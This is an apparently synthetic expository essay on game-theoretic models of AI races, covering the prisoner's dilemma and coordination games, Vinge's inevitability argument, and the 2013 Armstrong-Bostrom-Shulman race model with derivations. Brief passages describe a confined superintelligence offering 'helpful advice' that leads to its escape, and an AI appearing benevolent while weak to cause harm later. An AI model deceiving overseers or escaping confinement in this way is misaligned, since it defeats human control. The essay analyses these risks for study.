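# From informal inevitability arguments to formal models of AI development races

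## What a race is, and how game theory describes one

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that such competition would push AI past human ability even if every government feared the result. Since 2013, researchers have put such arguments into mathematical form, mostly with game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Their models differ considerably, but nearly all rest on a few ideas that one small example can illustrate.

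The prize in the race has had several names. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Vinge adopted this reasoning and used the word Singularity for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and our old ways of predicting the future stop working. Writers today more often use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses them.

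Those who favour racing think it matters a great deal who develops AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs their argument before criticising it. On this argument, whoever controls AGI can automate most labour, including research. Faster research brings economic superiority, which leads to military superiority and finally to a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, also lists smaller gains, such as influence over standards and access to new markets. It is disputed whether a lead would bring any of these gains, but developers' belief that it would is enough to start competition.

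### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other has decided. Game theorists call the developers players and the two options strategies. Each player has a payoff for each of the four possible outcomes, a number that is higher the more the player likes that outcome. Payoffs need not be money. As Nachbar (2023) explains in *Game Theory Basics I*, they can reflect altruism, envy or a concern for national security, so players need not be selfish.

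The table shows the payoffs to one developer. The rival faces the same table with the places exchanged.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 4 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these same numbers at one stage of their argument. A developer that races while its rival pauses wins the prize and gets 4, while the rival gets nothing. If both pause, they are safe and get 3 each. If both race, neither gets far ahead and both run a serious risk, so each gets 1.

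A player's best reply is the option with the highest payoff given what the rival does. If the rival pauses, racing yields 4 and pausing yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and pausing yields 0. Racing is the best reply in both cases, which makes it a strictly dominant strategy, meaning one that yields more than the alternative whatever the rival does. A developer with these preferences races without needing to guess its rival's character or plans.

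The rival has the same reasons to race, so both race and each gets 1. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. A developer that switched to pausing would get 0 instead of 1. The game has no other equilibrium. If both pause, either developer can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing, and if only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too.

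Yet both would have preferred the 3 they would have received from a joint pause. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at RAND in 1950, and its name comes from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor separately tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs. The temptation to defect alone must exceed the reward for joint cooperation, which must exceed the punishment for joint defection, which must exceed the payoff for cooperating alone. Here the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Because only the order matters, the two developers would make the same choices if the payoffs were 400, 3, 2 and −50.

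The two developers would still race if they first promised each other to pause, because each gains by racing whether or not it believes the other's promise. They would also race if one moved first and the other saw its move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* works through this sequential version and reaches the same outcome, because the second player does better by defecting whatever the first has done.

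### When racing alone pays less

The payoff for racing alone might instead be 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Perhaps the lead brings less than the lone racer had hoped, or the danger of a rushed system cancels the gain.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 2 | 1 |

A developer whose rival races still does best by racing (a payoff of 1 rather than 0), but one whose rival pauses now does best by pausing (3 rather than 2). Neither strategy is dominant any longer, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers pause and one in which both race. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call it a trust dilemma, and they think the international competition for superintelligence is one.

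In the coordination game, the payoffs in the table determine how much a developer must trust its rival for pausing to be the better choice. Let *q* be the probability the developer assigns to its rival pausing. The average payoff is then 3*q* for pausing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for racing, so pausing is better when *q* is above one half. (This calculation treats the payoffs as amounts and not just as a ranking, and different amounts would give a different threshold.) A developer that thinks its rival more likely than not to race will therefore race too, even though both would prefer that neither did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 3*q* for pausing and 1 + 3*q* for racing, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *q*. Evidence that a rival is holding back can therefore change a developer's choice in the coordination game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played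 once.

The border between the two games is where racing alone pays exactly 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead in AI may well not bring domination, arrive at this payoff, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They are right that it is no longer strictly dominant. But at 3, racing never does worse than pausing and does better if the rival races, so the slightest doubt that the rival will pause is enough to tip a developer into racing. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses only if racing alone pays less than 3.

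Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring which game developers are in from how fast they go. Many people could be building AI very fast even if speed is not each player's best selfish move, because they may have misjudged their payoffs. Grace compares this to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

### Harm that falls on others

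An external cost falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and pays nothing for the damage downstream. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing imposes an external cost. Whatever its rival does, a developer that switches from pausing to racing raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 3, from 3 to 0 if the rival pauses or from 4 to 1 if the rival races. When both switch, each gains 1 from its own racing and loses 3 from the other's, so each ends up 2 worse off.

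An equilibrium can be bad for every player. It requires only that no player would gain by changing strategy alone, and a player deciding alone has no reason to consider how the choice harms the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with soldiers facing an attack. Each sees that one soldier is unlikely to decide the battle, and that running is safer for him whichever side wins. If they all reason this way, the army flees, even if the soldiers are brave and each would have preferred that everyone stand and fight.

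A disaster caused by AI would be an external cost on a far larger scale. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats faster AI development as a harm that each developer imposes on the rest, on the grounds that powerful systems endanger everyone, whoever develops them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of control over a superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. The comparison with the factory is imperfect here, since part of the harm falls on whoever caused it. That part gives a developer a reason for restraint, but the harm to others does so only if the developer cares about them.

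A shared risk of disaster also affects a race differently from a penalty of the same size. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose that if either developer races, the risk of disaster lowers both developers' expected payoffs by 2. Racing alone then yields 2, racing together yields −1, and pausing while the rival races yields −2. A joint pause still yields 3. Each developer now does best by matching its rival, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game. Suppose instead that a government imposes a fine of 2 on every developer that races. Racing alone again yields 2 and racing together −1, but pausing while the rival races still yields 0, so each developer does best by pausing whatever its rival does.

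The racer loses 2 either way, but the fine ends the race because a developer can avoid it by stopping. A developer whose rival is already racing faces the disaster whether or not it stops, so it may as well compete. This example assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If it does add some, the incentive to join is weaker. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption in their game and find the same switch. Their two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma while the expected gain from a better chance of coming first exceeds the shared cost, and in a coordination game once the cost is larger.

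These payoffs reflect the welfare of people outside the game only if the players care about it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms to which a disaster matters only because it ends their own profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also took some of society's losses into account.

### Staying out of a race and being careful in one

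"Pause" and "race" are crude options, and the word "race" combines two questions. One is whether anyone abstains, either by staying out or by stopping when it could continue. The other is how careful the competitors are, for example how much testing they give up for speed. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. Two companies might both refuse to stop and still take great care. Or every company but one might quit, and the remaining company, with no rivals behind it, could take all the time it needed.

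Many models let competitors choose only how careful to be, not whether to race. In the 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, every team competes and decides how much safety to trade for speed. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies likewise cannot leave the race, and each chooses Safe or Unsafe in every round. Against a safe rival, Unsafe earns 2.4 and Safe earns 1.0; against an unsafe rival, Unsafe earns 2.0 and Safe earns 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last. The company that has made more progress then takes a prize of 100. Each company's unsafe choices affect a final random draw that can wipe out everything it has earned. The draw doesn't affect the rival's earnings, so the game doesn't model a catastrophe that strikes both companies.

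Abraham and colleagues also leave out abstention. They assume that exactly one country will build AGI, and each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. AGI therefore arrives even if both choose the baseline, so cooperation in their model makes the race more careful but doesn't stop it.

Other models mix the two questions. Roussel and colleagues let states pause, but they treat a pause as the top of a safety scale. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a level of 0.85, meaning a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state with a large enough lead can pause and still win. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed between a standstill and a maximum, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that the firms cannot change, so their only precaution is to slow down or, at the extreme,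 stop.

Vinge's inevitability argument, that competition will bring about advanced AI whatever anyone wants, is primarily about abstaining from AI development. Much of the later mathematics is about how much care developers take. It also covers factors Vinge left out, such as the number of rivals, how hostile they are to one another and what they know of each other's progress. Which of its results sharpened the original reasoning, and which overturned it?

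## The case that competition makes advanced AI unavoidable

Vinge's argument takes up a few paragraphs under the heading "Can the Singularity Be Avoided?" and begins with the possibility that the Singularity can't happen at all. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the idea of thinking machines, and nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a 1992 workshop Vinge describes, most participants thought hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could have made the computers of the day ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge thought, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come.

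Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." The "if" leaves open whether brains and computers make it possible, and the rest of the sentence rests on three claims about competition, any of which could be true without the others. The participation claim is that rivals will keep developing AI even if all of them fear the outcome. The prohibition claim is that a ban only changes who gets the technology first. The safety claim is that competition favours the less restrained system, so developers cut precautions.

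### Why rivals would keep going

Vinge expects progress to continue even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it", because automation brings a competitive advantage that he calls economic, military and "even artistic". He attaches this advantage to every advance in automation and not just to the final machine, which makes the argument much stronger. A company that automates one more task profits this year, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Governments that fear superintelligence still have a reason to pursue the next advance, and they may not recognise the one that produces it. Vinge thought it might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were "just tweaking some parameters".

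The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, has described a more general mechanism. His early academic work was on technological determinism, a family of views that give technology a large and partly independent role in shaping society. In a February 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe cites a well-known saying that technology merely opens a door, and adds that "military economic competition" then forces us through it. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others come under pressure to adopt it. Those that refuse eventually lose resources to those that accept.

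This is a process of selection, and it does not require anyone to want the overall result. Dafoe's best example is farming. The evidence suggests that the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell after the agricultural revolution and stayed low until the industrial one, yet farming spread. He also cites Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the density of transistors on a chip, and the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to their prewar paths within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. These two cases support the participation claim less well. They show that large trends can be regular and hard to deflect, but engineers wanted denser chips and the Germans and Japanese wanted to recover, whereas farming seems to have left people worse off.

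Even farming is an imperfect analogy for superintelligence. Farmers could outcompete foragers because farming made their groups larger and stronger, whatever its effect on the typical farmer. A machine that destroyed the first group to build it would give that group no advantage for selection to favor. Dafoe's mechanism therefore explains the spread of useful automation better than it explains why anyone would build a machine they expected to kill them.

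Shulman and Armstrong (2011) suggest why a state might be tempted to take the final step despite the danger. Carl Shulman was then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, and he and Stuart Armstrong later wrote the 2013 race model with Bostrom. They argue that an AI race, unlike most arms races, may be "winner-take-all". A state whose rival has better drones can still protect itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But an intelligence explosion would speed up all further research, so a state only a few months behind could end up many technological generations behind. A gap that large might let the leader safely disarm even nuclear-armed rivals.

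A lead of months or years would not be unusual. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the second of them, the Soviet Union, had the help of extensive espionage. If an intelligence explosion were fast enough, a similar lead would let the leader make its monopoly permanent. States that distrust their rivals with such power, or want it for themselves, would have strong incentives to push ahead. Vinge's governments continue despite fearing the machine, while the states that Shulman and Armstrong describe continue partly because they also fear one another.

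History offers little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to choose between building the bomb and avoiding a serious risk of extinction. As Shulman and Armstrong point out, the episode is therefore relatively weak evidence of what leaders would do if they faced that choice.

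### Why a ban would fail

Vinge (1993) spends half a sentence on prohibition in the NASA symposium version of *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He writes that the advantage of automation is so compelling that forbidding advances in it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He mentions customs as well as laws, so the claim also covers professional norms and voluntary restraint, such as the relinquishment of dangerous technologies that the computer scientist Bill Joy called for in 2000.

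A lawmaker would also have trouble deciding what to forbid. Vinge lists an AI project as only one of several routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up", biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect, or people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman. He calls combining people and machines intelligence amplification, and thinks it is very likely easier than AI alone. He adds that most people working on it don't recognise it as such. His examples include better decision-support software, teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and the internet. A law against building thinking machines would not cover any of these, and extending it to them would forbid much of ordinary computing.

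By the 2000s the prohibition claim had become a standard reply to proposals for regulation. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, reports that several writers had called for rules to slow the field and allow more time for safety. Believers in a coming Singularity answered that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and some pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman tests the comparison by examining how AI and nuclear weapons differ.

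Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware, so a treaty would require extremely intrusive monitoring of both. (Leading systems have since come to need huge data centres, which are much harder to hide.) If a country breaks a nuclear treaty, other states can punish it once they find out, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might by then be strong enough to withstand any sanction. Politicians would also find it very hard to restrict ordinary AI, which brings large economic and humanitarian gains, because of a distant and unfamiliar danger.

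But states would also gain more from an AI treaty than they gain from nuclear ones. Deterrence has been fairly stable, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so one more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat to the rest. Developing an AI capable of an intelligence explosion would put every state at risk, either from an accident or from the military dominance of whoever succeeded. Shulman and Armstrong add that early AI systems might help enforce safety rules. They conclude that states have more reason to agree about AI than about nuclear weapons but would find it harder to do so. This makes a ban difficult, but Vinge made the stronger claim that a ban would only change who wins.

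A defender of the prohibition claim can reply that a ban has to last. The most careful statement of this thought is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) presents in *The Future of Humanity* as a bold version of a more modest idea. According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological development "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, short-term funding choices affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. If researchers neglect one route, they may reach the same capability by another, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" is enough.

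The conjecture helps explain why Vinge could be so confident that there would always be a "someone else", although it doesn't involve rivalry. Suppose that each party able to build a banned system has an independent 5% chance of building it. With two such parties, the chance that at least one builds it is about 10%. With 20 it is 64%, and with 100 it is above 99%. If general progress keeps making the system cheaper to build, more and more parties will be able to build it, and a ban that looks secure today will probably fail later even if nearly everyone respects it.

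The calculation also shows how a ban might succeed. Governments can try to limit how many parties are able to build the system by controlling what they need to build it, and can make each party less willing to defy the ban by punishing those who do. The parties' choices are also not fully independent, since a state may comply because it sees others complying. If these measures kept the chance of defiance low enough for long enough, the conjecture would be false. Bostrom allows for this, writing that the conjecture fails if some important capability depends on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though science continues elsewhere. A permanently successful ban on superintelligence would be such a case, so using the conjecture to prove that no ban can last assumes the conclusion.

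Bostrom's conjecture is also weaker than Vinge's argument in ways that matter for policy. It includes no date, so a delay of a century would be consistent with it. It doesn't imply that people will use a capability once they have it. Bostrom also thinks the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place at the time.

Opponents of AI arms control still argue from national power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the rapidly growing investment in AI by the United States, China and other states to its potential to amplify a state's power. Their title is a warning against arms control, which makes sense only if governments could choose it. Vinge predicted that someone would build advanced AI whatever laws governments passed. A person who thinks a treaty would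 hold but make the world worse can accept the warning and still reject Vinge's prediction.

### Why the more dangerous machine would win

Vinge considers whether builders could contain superintelligence if nobody can prevent it. He took this suggestion from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge answers physical confinement and built-in rules separately, and only his answer about rules depends on competition.

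Vinge argues against physical confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get a year of thought in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Even a developer with no rivals would face this problem.

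Vinge thinks that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also leave it clearly less able than machines without them, and so "human competition would favor the development of the more dangerous models". This safety claim assumes that effective rules built into a machine's mind reduce its ability, and that people in competition will choose the abler machine even though it is more dangerous. Vinge defends neither assumption at any length. The first could be false for some restraints. If customers will pay more for a system that reliably follows instructions, a developer can make its system safer and more competitive at the same time. The safety claim holds only for precautions that make a system less competitive by reducing its performance more than they make it competitive by increasing trust.

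Vinge's argument also differs from most later models in that safety makes the finished machine permanently weaker, rather than making a careful team finish later. A team with a long enough lead can absorb a delay. But if its machine is permanently weaker, even a large lead may not help, because a rival can build an unrestrained machine years later and overtake it. The leader would have to use its lead to stop others from building one.

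Shulman and Armstrong describe a trade-off between speed and supervision. Giving AI systems more computing power lets them think faster or run as more copies. Either would greatly speed up progress, but would also make it impossible for people to supervise the systems in detail. Systems that must act at such speeds would need very general methods of making decisions, which are harder to predict and constrain. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to give up supervision even after the system is built. Testing may also fail to reveal the danger in time, since a system could appear benevolent while it is weak and cause great harm once it is powerful.

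They also argue that the race would tend to favour the states that thought the danger smallest or worried about it least. Suppose several states estimate the danger, their estimates are right on average, and each moves faster the safer it thinks AI is. The state in front will then tend to be one that has underestimated the danger. Competition can therefore make the outcome more dangerous even if no state knowingly accepts more risk than it should. This argument about the selection of builders adds considerably to Vinge's safety claim, which concerns the selection of machines.

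### What people could still influence

Vinge called the Singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, but he still saw a role for human choice. He noted that people are the ones who start it, just as something small starts even the largest avalanche, and that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions" so that events unfold in a less hostile way. He admitted that, as with an avalanche, it may be unclear which push is the right one.

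This qualification is hard to reconcile with the safety claim. If competition favors the more dangerous machine, it should also undo any early attempt to make AI gentler that leaves a machine less capable. Such attempts can last only if they put their developers at little disadvantage or bring an advantage of their own. The projects Vinge proposes mostly satisfy this condition. They keep people involved by combining human intuition with computer power, and he says that one of them, portable access to computers and networks, already attracts a lot of effort because its economic advantages are well known.

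He had hoped to show that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he concedes that he did not. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be kinder. He claims only that his proposals may provide more options.

Dafoe reaches a similar position. Critics object that calling AGI inevitable leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives and gives developers an excuse. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what is possible, or their efforts will be offset by the system they are trying to change. But he also believes that in pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals, and he gives this as a reason for advising DeepMind's leaders from inside the company. He and his critics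 disagree about whether the decision to build AGI at all could be one of these moments.

Vinge himself seems to have become less confident. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, his notes for a computing conference, Vinge (2005) treats the Singularity as one scenario among several. He calls it "a little extreme" and "the most likely of the non-disasters", which allows for a catastrophe happening first. Two years later he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

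### What the informal argument leaves unstated

Vinge names only "deadly fear" as a counterweight to the advantages of automation, and he never says how the two compare. Governments are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would still rather race alone than join a general pause, and in a coordination game if fear has reversed that preference. The participation claim could come true in either game. In the coordination game, however, it would come true because governments mistrust each other, and since they can sometimes reduce that mistrust, their participation would not be inevitable.

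Vinge knew the vocabulary of game theory but did not try to spell out the payoffs of the race itself. He used the vocabulary when discussing Good's proposal that we treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, remarking that the "game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate."

Vinge is no more definite about the rivals. The prohibition claim requires at least one "someone else", but he doesn't say whether ten competitors would be more reckless than two, or how much they would mind losing. He observes in passing that much of the deadliness of human competition may be unnecessary in a world where losers copy the winners' tricks and join the winners' enterprises. A developer who expects to be among such losers has little reason to take safety risks to win. Shulman and Armstrong mention permanent totalitarianism as a possible result of one nation's monopoly on an intelligence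 explosion. A government that expects this from its rival might accept a very large risk to avoid it.

The argument also leaves out what rivals know about each other. If the last step comes as a surprise, as Vinge expected, no team knows how far it has to go, let alone how far ahead the others are. A team that believed it was far behind might take desperate risks or give up, and one that knew it was far ahead might slow down.

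Vinge says little about how bad or how likely a disaster would be. He writes that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening, but he can also imagine a golden age. He gives no probabilities and doesn't say how far extra care would change them. Shulman and Armstrong think it "very probable" that a careful, centralised effort with plenty of time could avoid the risks. If they are right, most of the danger comes from haste, and how great it is depends on how much competition makes people rush.

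To work this out, they announced a simple game-theoretic model in which the risk of an accidental catastrophe depends on the number of competitors, how much chance affects development time, how much speed a competitor gains by accepting more risk, and the strength of preferences for developing safe AI first. The 2013 model they wrote with Bostrom makes several of the missing quantities explicit. According to the abstract published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger of a disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

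## The 2013 model of a race between AI teams

Vinge argued that competition would make AI dangerous but did not estimate how dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, presents a model for calculating the probability that a race ends in disaster. That probability depends on how many teams compete, how much they mind losing, how far ability outweighs recklessness, and what the teams know about one another. Depending on the combination of these factors, the risk ranges from zero to near certainty, even when the teams are just as selfish and still racing.

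### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and anything else that makes it fast. Capabilities are random and independent, with every value between 0 and a maximum *µ* equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

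The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. A losing team's precautions do not reduce the risk, because that team never finishes its AI. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, while its rival has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.3 and 0.5, so the less capable team wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If the more capable team had won, the chance would have been 40%.

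A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, and teams with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the expected payoffs as *s* for the winner and (1 − *e*)*s* for each loser, where *s* is again the winner's safety level.

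Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so the maximum capability *µ* expresses the range of ability in units of that reduction. Armstrong and colleagues treat *µ* as a measure of how important capability is compared with risk-taking. If every team starts from total safety and *µ* is 0.5, the least capable team possible can overtake the most capable one by giving up slightly more than half its precautions. If *µ* is 5, a team that gives up all its precautions makes up only a fifth of the range.

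Even a team in a hurry has a reason to take precautions, because winning with a safety level of 0 makes disaster certain. *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises this point about the book's brief description of the model. If precautions did not benefit the team taking them, no team would take them, even without competitors. Bostrom wrote that a race may drive precautions down to the minimum, but in many models of this kind it only drives them below the desirable level. A team will often accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for a lower chance of disaster if it wins.

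Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium of this game. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, as each team cuts its precautions a little in response to cuts by the others. They solve the game separately for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's.

### When teams know nobody's capability

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to a state in which teams don't know their own capability. Organisations knew what people and resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would succeed, so they couldn't tell how much progress those resources would bring.

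Since nothing distinguishes one team from another, consider an equilibrium in which all of them choose the same safety level *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now suppose one team considers cutting its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*.

The cut helps only if it turns a loss into a win. This happens when the team's capability is less than *ε* below its best rival's. The team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length *µ*, so the chance that it falls in this window is *ε*/*µ*, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore *ε* × *es*/*µ*.

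But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and in that case the cut makes its AI *ε* more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

If the gain is larger than the loss, every team wants to cut further. If the loss is larger, every team wants to add precautions. The teams are content where the two are equal:

*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

A safety level can't exceed 1, so teams choose total safety whenever *µ* is at least *en*. The risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*) when *µ* is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. For example, if three teams have an enmity of 1 and *µ* is 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If *µ* were 3, they would choose total safety.

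The three teams in the coin-toss race gain nothing from the added danger, because they have all cut their precautions by the same amount and each still has a one-in-three chance of winning, as it would if all three had chosen total safety. Each would prefer that all three choose total safety, but if they did, each could gain by cutting its own precautions a little. The teams face the same problem as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that they choose from a range of safety levels and settle partway down it.

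### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability *x* can base its precautions on it, so the equilibrium is now a rule *s*(*x*) that gives a safety level for every capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to discard some of its capability. A team with capability *x* therefore wins if all its *n* − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

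A small cut *ε* again costs the team *ε* times its chance of winning. It again gains *es* whenever the cut takes the team past a rival that would have beaten it. There is one complication, which is that abler rivals also take more precautions. If safety rises by *k* for each extra unit of capability, scores rise by only 1 − *k*, so the teams are closer together in score than in capability. A cut of *ε* then takes a team past rivals whose capability is up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) higher than its own. The chance that the best rival is in this band is (*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻²/*µ*ⁿ⁻¹ times the width of the band. Setting gain equal to loss and cancelling what the two sides share leaves

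*es*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *k*) = *x*.

Replacing *s* with *kx* gives *ek*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, and so *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1). The rule is

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4, and a team with a capability of 0.1 chooses 0.05. The weaker team takes more risk because a low safety level hurts it only if it wins, and it probably won't. The rule doesn't depend on the maximum capability, *µ*. Raising *µ* lowers by the same proportion both a team's chance of winning and its chance of narrowly overtaking the other team, so its best choice stays the same.

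The overall risk is the average of 1 − *s*(*x*) over the capabilities the winner might have. The most capable of *n* teams has an average capability of *nµ*/(*n* + 1). If *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, no team reaches total safety and the risk is 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)). If *µ* is higher, sufficiently capable teams reach total safety, so only races without such a team are dangerous. The risk is then (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ).

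### When everyone's capability is public

Once the teams know all the capabilities, the most capable team knows that it can win, and the only uncertainty is how careful it can be without being overtaken. That depends on its lead over the second most capable team. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while losing is worth half of 0.7, or 0.35, so the follower overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower has to go below 0.3 to win, and losing is already worth 0.3. The follower then gains nothing by overtaking, so 0.6 is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still be sure of winning.

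More generally, write Δ for the leader's advantage in capability. To win, the follower must accept a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. If it loses, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It stays behind as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means as long as *es* is no greater than Δ. The leader therefore chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

A leading team takes every precaution if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity. Two equally capable teams take no precautions, however capable they are. When there are more than two teams, those in third place and below don't affect the leader's choice once capabilities are known, although the second-place team is likely to be closer to the leader when there are many teams.

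The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1). If *µ* is below *e*, the risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). If *µ* is *e* or more, some leads are larger than the leader needs for total safety, and the excess doesn't reduce the risk further. Armstrong and colleagues account for this by adding (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) to the expression above.

### The risks for two teams

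With two teams, the formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, *µ* = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ***e* = 1, *µ* = 2** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ***e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

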